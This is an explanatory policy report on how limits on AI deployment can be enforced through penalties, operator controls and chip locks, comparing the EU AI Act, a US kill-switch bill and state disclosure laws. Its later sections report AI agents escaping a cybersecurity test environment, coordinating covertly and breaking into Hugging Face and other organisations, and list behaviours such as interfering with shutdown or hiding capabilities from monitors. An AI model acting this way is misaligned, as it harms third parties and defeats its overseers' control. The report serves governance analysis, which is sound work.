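# Enforcing limits on AI deployment: what law can stop and what hardware can stop

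## What must happen before a legal ban stops a running AI system

Limits on AI deployment are rules about who may make a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model available for use, to whom, and on what conditions. Legislatures set these limits in statutes, trade ministries in export regulations, and AI companies in their own safety policies. Deployment covers any use of a model, whether by the general public, selected customers or the staff of the company that built it. Enforcing a limit means making it hold in practice, which takes separate work because a computer with a model on its disks and electricity to run on will run the model whether or not a law forbids it.

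Governments have long experience of enforcing limits on exported goods and nuclear material, but very little with AI. The first US order to withdraw a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) went to the developer Anthropic in June 2026. Whether any such order works depends first on where the model is and who holds the machines that run it.

### How a model comes to be running

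A current AI model is a network of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between those units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, the stage of training that uses the most computation exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A second stage refines the model for particular uses, leaving the developer with files of weights. To run the model, which engineers call inference, someone loads those files into the memory of AI chips and supplies an input. The chips combine the input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an answer.

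*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit connection. During training, developers also routinely spread many copies of the weights across different machines and save intermediate versions.

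The hardware used for training fills buildings and stays in place for months, but enforcing a rule about deployment may require finding something the size of a server cabinet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore treats the capacities to restrict training and to restrict inference as separate. Controls on training cannot stop a dangerous system that already exists.

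### Hosted, open-weight and internal deployment

Who can switch off a model depends on where its weights are stored. Users of a hosted model reach it over the internet, through a chat application or an interface for other programs, while the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partners run. Every request passes through a server that the company controls. That server is a control point, a place where somebody can block a use of AI. Through it, the company can send a correction to all users at once or cut them all off.

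An open-weight model has no such place, because its developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall the existing copies and a determined person will find one. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. The report put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a ban reaches only hosted models, people may therefore be able to download something comparable in less than a year.

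The third case is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is as easy to switch off as a hosted model, but outsiders may not know it exists. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them write code or start new training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, the most advanced future systems will be used inside the companies that develop them before anyone else gets them. A limit that applies only from public release would not cover that period.

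### Six steps from a rule to its effect

Suppose a country forbids the deployment of any model that can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help. An invented developer, Marlowe, has a model called Heron that can do this. Marlowe's engineers use Heron every day, paying customers reach it through a cloud partner, and a smaller version, Heron Mini, which is also capable enough to fall under the ban, has been free to download for a month. Before the ban stops anything, six things have to happen:

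1. A rule exists that covers the case.
2. Someone learns of a breach.
3. An authority issues an order.
4. The order reaches a party able to act.
5. That party performs a technical act.
6. Someone confirms the result.

Marlowe's lawyers will first ask whether "deployment" includes use by the company's own engineers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reports that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, but that uncertainty leaves room for a lawsuit. Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025, as having no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside the company. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers internal use but leaves its trigger word, "extensively", undefined. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats coverage under the EU's AI Act as an open question, while Kwon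 and Casper lean towards coverage because the Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

The ban must also define the forbidden ability, and a test with a pass mark would be enough. A ban on models with an "unacceptable impact on society" would be much harder to apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) explains that such norms require judgment in context that no fixed technical rule can safely replace.

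Next, the authority has to find out about the system. It can learn about the hosted Heron from customers who complain, researchers who probe it, journalists who write about it and competitors who take it apart. None of these sources exists for the internal Heron. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. California and New York try to solve it with quarterly summaries of internal use and deadlines for reporting incidents (15 days and 72 hours respectively), but as of January 2026 neither state had an independent way to check what companies reported. The problem extends beyond internal use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on companies' own figures for the computation behind a model. Better ways of monitoring are still being researched, and *The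 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities secure infrastructure to make outside authorities aware of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. For now, the authority will probably hear about the internal Heron from Marlowe itself, from a whistleblower, or after an accident.

An official with the power to do so then has to issue an order that names the right thing. A model is different from a product; ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and other software. If the order names Marlowe's chat application, other programs can still use the same weights. If it names one version of Heron, Marlowe's engineers may have moved on to the next, because companies can change internal systems continuously, without the numbered releases that customers expect.

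Delivering the order to someone who can carry it out is often difficult. Marlowe has an office in the country, but its cloud partner's machines may be in another, where the order has no force. An order against Heron Mini has no useful recipient, because Marlowe can take down its own download page, but only the thousands of people who hold copies can stop running them.

Someone must then shut the system down, which for the hosted Heron means refusing requests, revoking customers' access keys and unloading the weights from the chips. A company that never prepared for this may block the main route into the system but miss others, such as automated agents still working through tasks they began before the order. Compliance on paper offers little protection because, according to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed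 agent lacks meaningful controls at the moment of use.

Confirming that the system has stopped is the step most easily forgotten. If an inspector sends Heron a request from a customer account and it fails, that proves only that this route of access is closed. Checking that the engineers have stopped using Heron requires access to Marlowe's machines. No one can currently prove that the model no longer exists, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training process would not prove deletion, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical side effects of the hardware, and the developer is in the best position to try. An authority can reasonably hope to confirm that a service has ended, but it should not promise that the model is gone.

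If each of the six steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six succeed only about 53 times in a hundred (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Assuming independence makes this estimate too low for a willing company, which improves nearly every step at once, and too high for a company bent on evasion, which will look for the weakest step and needs only that one to fail.

### Three ways of enforcing a limit

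Marlowe's government can enforce a limit in three ways. It can punish the act with fines, prison or the loss of a licence, to influence what Marlowe chooses to do. It can rely on an operator control, a technical block that the company running the system installs and operates, voluntarily or because the law requires it. Or it can require a hardware lock, a function in or beside the chip that prevents or slows computation unless a set condition holds, such as a valid permit, regardless of what the chip's user wants.

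In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig set out the theory behind this choice. He distinguished four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. For Lessig, architecture is the physical world as we find it, including the parts that people built. On the internet, the architecture is software and hardware. A government can use any of the four constraints. To reduce smoking, it can ban cigarettes in some places, pay for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, tax tobacco, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine in cigarettes. In the last case, the law works by changing the product.

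In *Code 2.0*, Lessig (2006) calls the constraints of architecture "self-executing" and uses a door as his example. "A locked door is not a command", he writes; it is a physical constraint. If someone tries to break into a neighbour's empty house, the lock stops him at the door, whereas trespass law punishes him only after the break-in. Law works only on people who know something about it, and it has no effect without police, prosecutors and courts. The lock needs none of these institutions at the moment of the attempt, and it stops even a thief who doesn't know it is there.

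Applied to AI, the differences come out roughly as follows.

| | Penalties on people | Operator control | Hardware lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the breach, though fear of the penalty may prevent it | At each request | Before or during the computation |
| Discretion | Officials and judges weigh the case | Company staff set the block and can waive it | None at the moment of use; someone fixes the conditions beforehand |
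| Precision | Can depend on purpose and intent | Can single out a customer, a request or a model version | Acts on chips and amounts of computation |
| Reversibility | Slow, through appeal or pardon | Usually quick, if the company kept the weights | Quick with a new permit, unless the lock itself has failed |
| Cooperation | Needs an offender within reach who fears the penalty | Needs a company that is willing, or that a court can compel | Needs a chipmaker to build it and a user unable to remove it |

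The hardware lock looks strongest on timing but weakest on precision, since a chip multiplies numbers in much the same way for Heron as for a permitted model. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and network traffic have told AI training apart from other computing with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Picking out one forbidden model requires a finer distinction than separating training from other computing.

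A government that wants to stop Heron this year will have to use penalties and operator controls, because enforcement built into chips is not ready. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated restrictions at the data-centre level as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdle stood in the way. They rated the readiness of restrictions that rely on special hardware features as low, their label for ideas that lack even working prototypes. Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms still placed enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. It cited an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide enough use another four years.

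### Where the comparison with a lock is loose

In *Regulation by Software* (2005), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann accepts that software constrains people as law does, but objects to treating it as a kind of building. He grants that a program, like a wall, works automatically and prevents an act instead of punishing it later. But programmers can make software, unlike a wall, do almost anything they can describe exactly, and this flexibility has drawbacks. People subject to a program may be unable to find out what it forbids. The program may also fail all at once, because changing a single bit can break it. Operator controls are software, and a chip that checks permits will depend on software too, so a mistake in the permit system could halt a hospital's chips as quickly as Marlowe's.

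A lock works without anyone enforcing it, but someone has to install it and decide who gets a key. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig reminded readers who thought the internet had no regulators that "people write the code." To keep children away from pornography, he proposed a statute that would require browser makers to add a setting that marks the user as a minor, and would require websites to block any browser that sends the mark. Software would handle the routine marking and blocking, but a legislature would have to act first, and somebody would have to pursue the websites that ignored the signal.

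A lock on AI chips needs the same groundwork. Someone must have the power to require the lock, set the permit's conditions and hold the cryptographic key that signs the permit. Much of the six-step chain then happens before the chip leaves the factory, so the authority does not have to rely on Marlowe to obey later. The lock also removes the point at which a person could have refused. Lessig observes that a court enforcing a contract can decline to impose a ruinous forfeiture, whereas code imposes it automatically. This is one reason some people object to perfect enforcement even of good rules.

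Even when a technical lock exists, it can be legally unclear who must open or close it. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to the locked iPhone of a suspected terrorist, and Apple contested the FBI's right to do so. According to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), the FBI hired a private party to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute, so the court never decided whether the government could compel Apple to provide access.

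## Finding the legal power to stop a deployment

An official who wants to stop Heron needs a law that allows it, and many AI rules do not. Some only oblige companies to publish documents. Others let an authority fine the company while the model keeps running. To find out whether a rule can stop a deployment, it helps to put five questions to its text:

1. Does it let an authority stop the model, or only fine the company?
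2. What has to happen first?
3. Whom does it bind?
4. How quickly can the authority act?
5. How would the authority hear of a breach?

The legal power to stop a deployment differs a good deal among the EU's AI Act, a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
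|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or fine | The Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a refusal | The Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown and fine each day of refusal | Duties to publish and report; Kwon and Casper describe no stop power |
| Trigger | A withdrawal must be "necessary and appropriate" | An incident that has already happened | A safety incident starts a reporting deadline |
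| Who is bound | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies with large revenue from very expensive models | Large frontier developers |
| Speed | No fixed deadline for a withdrawal | "As soon as practicable" | 15 days to report in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Source of information | Requests, evaluations, whistleblowers, business customers | Company reports, subpoenas | Company reports and quarterly summaries |

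### The EU's power is a request with a fine behind it

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These are models that can perform many different tasks, and they include every frontier chatbot.

The Commission would normally begin with *Article 91*, which requires the provider to supply documents and information on request. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models), the Commission can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, sets the detailed rules. The Commission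 can demand the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators tried.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither article allows the Commission to switch the model off itself.

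For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the model earns more than that in a year, the company could in principle pay and keep deploying it, although the Commission would presumably try to fine it again. Whether penalties can accumulate daily is unclear. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its list of what the Commission must consider when setting an amount, but the paragraph that grants the power mentions only fines. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, and under the July regulation the provider has at least 21 days to answer.

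Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to withdraw the model only has to meet the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore ask Marlowe to withdraw Heron without having evaluated it. A careful official would probably evaluate it anyway, because Marlowe's lawyers will ask why the withdrawal was necessary, and a newspaper article about Heron would be weak evidence.

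How long this takes depends mostly on the Commission's usual practice, because Article 93 sets no timetable and makes a preliminary dialogue with the provider optional. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes compliance dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient.

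The July regulation provides a faster route by allowing urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings open. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must show both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears to exist on first examination. If Marlowe has done all the assessments and filed all the paperwork, the Commission may therefore be unable to use this route, even if Heron still seems dangerous.

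The urgent route also seems to have a weaker legal basis than Article 93. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set out "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards. A provider facing an interim ban could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create a power to ban, and that Article 101 lists fines for defying an Article 93 measure but not for defying interim measures. The Commission could reply that urgent protection is part of running proceedings properly. A court would have to decide, and it would be better to have that decision before an emergency.

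Article 93 gives the Commission power only over the provider, not over Marlowe's cloud partner or a customer who has built Heron into another product.

The Commission has several channels for reporting breaches, but its general complaints form excludes the obligations of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A member of the public who catches Heron probing a power station cannot use the form to report Marlowe for breaking those obligations. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on somebody else's model have their own complaints channel. The most likely informants about Heron are therefore Marlowe's staff and business customers, who know the most but also depend on Marlowe for money.

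### The first requests for information

The AI Office began by sending requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first letters to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal news site Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the letters on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

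Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the Commission's informal dialogues. Much of this first round was therefore about copyright and transparency, which will not stop a dangerous model, though it did show which companies respond to the Commission's requests.

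Going further requires staff, and published counts of them differ somewhat. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the whole AI Office has 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, puts the safety unit at over 40. By any of these counts, there are about as many technical staff as there were companies in the copyright round alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and it can appoint outside experts in the meantime.

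Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for stopping deployments, since a single evaluation of Heron could occupy much of the team. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt a business more than a one-time penalty.

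### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no general statute for withdrawing a dangerous model, though the government can restrict some models through export controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

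The kill switch of the title belongs to the company. Under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue within 90 days of enactment, each covered company must keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from running inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down altogether

The department must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model's responses, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. It has to weigh the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that relies on the model.

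If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to use any of these controls, in proportion to the danger. The company must act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, notify users, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit, remote data or a visit. An appeal does not suspend the order. These provisions cover most of the six steps between a rule and its effect, including confirmation, which the EU articles on withdrawal leave out.

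The bill would fail to reach Heron because of what triggers its emergency power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident that has already taken place. Although Heron can break into a power grid, the Secretary would have no emergency power over it until an incident occurred.

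Once an incident has occurred, though, the threshold can be low. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others, which require no damage, include a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, that last one could cover an AI agent that changes a safety setting without permission in order to finish a routine task. The requirement that the response be proportionate would presumably keep an official from shutting down a national service over it, but the bill leaves that to the official's judgment.

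It binds only big companies. A model is covered if developing it used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a model, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or similar means, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department can revise these definitions every year, and may need to. A start-up that launches its first giant model in January would not be covered that year, because it would have no qualifying revenue from the year before. A company that sells nothing and keeps its model for its own use would never be covered.

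Penalties, imposed after notice and a hearing, are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that entire amount in 25 days. A company with $20 billion in revenue would owe $600 million after 30 days, the same as a 3% fine, and the American penalty would keep growing after that. A daily penalty is the stronger design against a company large enough to absorb a single fine, and officials do not have to start a new case for every month of defiance.

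The department would learn of incidents mainly from the companies, which must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It could also issue subpoenas, but only if it suspected something.

### California and New York ask for paper

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper compare the two laws clause by clause and find that they put nearly identical duties on large frontier developers. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, review the framework every year, and publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. Both states give companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and longer to report other incidents.

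The laws differ mostly in who can find out what. New York makes large developers file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years, so the state knows whom it is regulating. California has no such register, but it protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to give them an anonymous internal channel. The RAISE Act, New York's law, has no equivalent. Combining the two approaches would help, because with only a register the state has little idea what the listed companies are running, and employees of an unregistered company may not know that the law covers them.

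Every duty in that list requires writing something down. Suppose Marlowe reports to California in its quarterly summary that its engineers rely on a model able to attack power grids. State officials can forward the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but Kwon and Casper describe no power that would let them order Marlowe to stop using Heron. The summary may also be hard to act on, because both laws require the company's conclusions but not the test data behind them. State disclosure laws could still help a great deal by providing evidence to another authority that has the power to stop a deployment. At present the federal government would have to find that power outside these laws.

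### Standards, company policies and the White House Accord

Much of what people call AI governance gives no public body the power to stop a deployment. Technical standards are the clearest case. The Kill Switch bill would have the government publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Engineers could use them to build a switch, and a customer could write them into a contract. But the standards would give nobody the authority to press the switch, and a company that ignored them would break no law.

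The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is more closely tied to the law. Providers sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. If a provider offers during a dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission make that commitment binding by decision. For instance, Marlowe might offer to keep Heron away from customers until it has better safeguards, and the Commission could then hold Marlowe to that. This may be the EU's most practical power to stop a deployment, because the company has already agreed to the commitment.

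Company safety policies depend on the company to enforce them. Under the code, signatories define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Kwon and Casper point out that a developer could therefore define internal use as low-risk and exempt it from strict safeguards. The American state laws require companies to publish their policies, and to publish any material change within 30 days, so a company can loosen a limit as long as it posts the new version. A published policy still has some value, because journalists and employees can compare it with what the company does.

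The White House has also relied on promises. On 4 August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to review a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, according to Mondaq (2026). The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump, followed on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before they have a common standard.

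An auditor inside Marlowe could examine the internal Heron and report what it is, which no state official can currently do. If Marlowe then kept using it, the auditor could object or resign. A company that missed the December deadline would break a promise to the president, but no one could make it stop unless a statute backed the accord.

### Models that never leave the company

The laws are weakest for systems like the internal Heron. Kwon and Casper attribute this to legislators borrowing from product regulation, where a manufacturer's duties begin when it sells a finished product. An internal AI system may have no comparable moment when duties would begin. Engineers try it on one task, then a few more, and after some months the company depends on it.

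The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require every developer of an advanced system to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even if it had released nothing, and would fine a refusal at least $1 million a day. But the bill's ban on deploying a system without complying would not cover the internal Heron, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The fine is limited too, because, as Kwon and Casper point out, officials cannot request materials from a company they do not know is covered.

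The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts earlier research, testing and development. The European Commission addresses this overlap in a set of questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). It treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are excepted, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and do not use a model with systemic risk. A frontier model has systemic risk, so Marlowe could not use the exception for Heron.

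This makes it likely that the Act covers the engineers' everyday use of Heron, though a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) guides interpretation and is not binding as an article is. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model still under test, and a company has an obvious reason to call its systems experimental for as long as possible. Even where the Act applies, Article 93's wording about restricting, withdrawing and recalling fits products on a market. To stop Marlowe's engineers, the Commission might do better to request a "mitigation measure", which is broad enough to include suspending internal use, but it would need an evaluation first.

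Timing is a separate problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with more training, new tools and new connections to other software. By March it may be able to do far more. Yet if the company judges each change too small to matter, it never has to report a new version. Signatories to the EU code are supposed to reassess a model when its computing power or access to tools changes, but the provider decides whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined". Detailed reports on a model's capabilities are due only when the company places it on the market. For an internal system, the AI Office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's procedures.

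Companies have reasonable objections to closing these gaps. A rule that treated each experiment as a deployment would create too much paperwork for researchers, and detailed reports could leak trade secrets to competitors. Kwon and Casper take both objections seriously, but they note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. Those industries also have secrets to protect, so the comparison is useful on confidentiality. It is weaker on timing, because reactor designs change far less often than AI systems do.

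### What the authorities knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Regulators find this sort of system the hardest to see. The dates of the incident are now public.

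According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. They had the power to stop it that day, but no outside official knew about the warning signs.

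According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It did not yet know who was responsible when it published that disclosure on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with the breach and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and made the link public the next day.

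By the time anyone outside OpenAI could have named the model in an order, the break-in had been over for a week. A shorter reporting deadline would have had a limited effect, because the due date also depends on when the clock starts. A 15-day deadline starting on 20 July would have made the report due on 4 August, two weeks after the public found out. New York's 72-hour deadline would have moved that to 23 July. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. A rule meant to prevent harm would have to make companies report near misses, and officials would then receive many alerts that lead to no harm.

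It is also unclear whether an authority could have used the powers described above. The Next Web doubts that Europe's reporting rules cover the internal model that did most of the work. OpenAI describes that model as a research prototype never meant for release. This description fits the testing exemption better than Heron's daily use would. The Commission may have a stronger case with OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, which Stan reports also took part.

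The Kill Switch bill has a similar problem. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave). OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a structured test throughout. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they entered another company's servers. I think most readers would agree that the government's argument is stronger, but a court might need months to reach that conclusion.

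On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. No public authority had ordered it to do so, and the public has only OpenAI's word that it did.

The European Commission heard before the public did. Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes an official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during separate tests. In a longer version of the report, carried by Euronext, the official added that the Commission would see whether to follow up "more formally".

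By the autumn, campaigners wanted the Commission to go much further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to back the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The same issue, dated 24 November, relays a report that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions four months after the breach, asking how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had done damage.

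## Carrying out a stop order on a model its developer hosts

In June 2026 the US government used its export controls, the rules on which goods and technical knowledge companies may send abroad, to stop a deployment. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals. Within hours Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and most customers had no access to them until July.

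### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

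Government testers had already examined Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards, shared among the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Then officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Amazon was an unusually well-placed informant because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models.

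Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

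The companies' public notices give a rough timetable of what followed. Anthropic announced the suspension at about 8:50 pm, assuming that the time in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026) is in UTC, as it appears to be. At 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The software company Notion posted its notice at 11:04 pm. Each notice may have gone out after the cut-off, but access through the main routes evidently ended within one evening.

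Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that it was working again on AWS. Even after the controls were withdrawn, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5.

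### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off any Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in.

A company that hosts a model can usually see which account a request comes from, who pays for it, roughly where the user is connecting from and which model the user wants. None of this establishes the user's citizenship, since a French engineer on a work visa may connect from Ohio and an American on holiday may connect from Paris. Even checking passports would misclassify some users, because US export rules do not treat foreign citizens who are permanent US residents as foreign persons.

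Business accounts are harder still, because the customer may be an American company while the user could be any of its employees or contractors. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign staff may use a restricted model through an internal tool or an autonomous agent that sends it requests automatically. To comply, Anthropic would have needed to know who was using each of its customers' programs.

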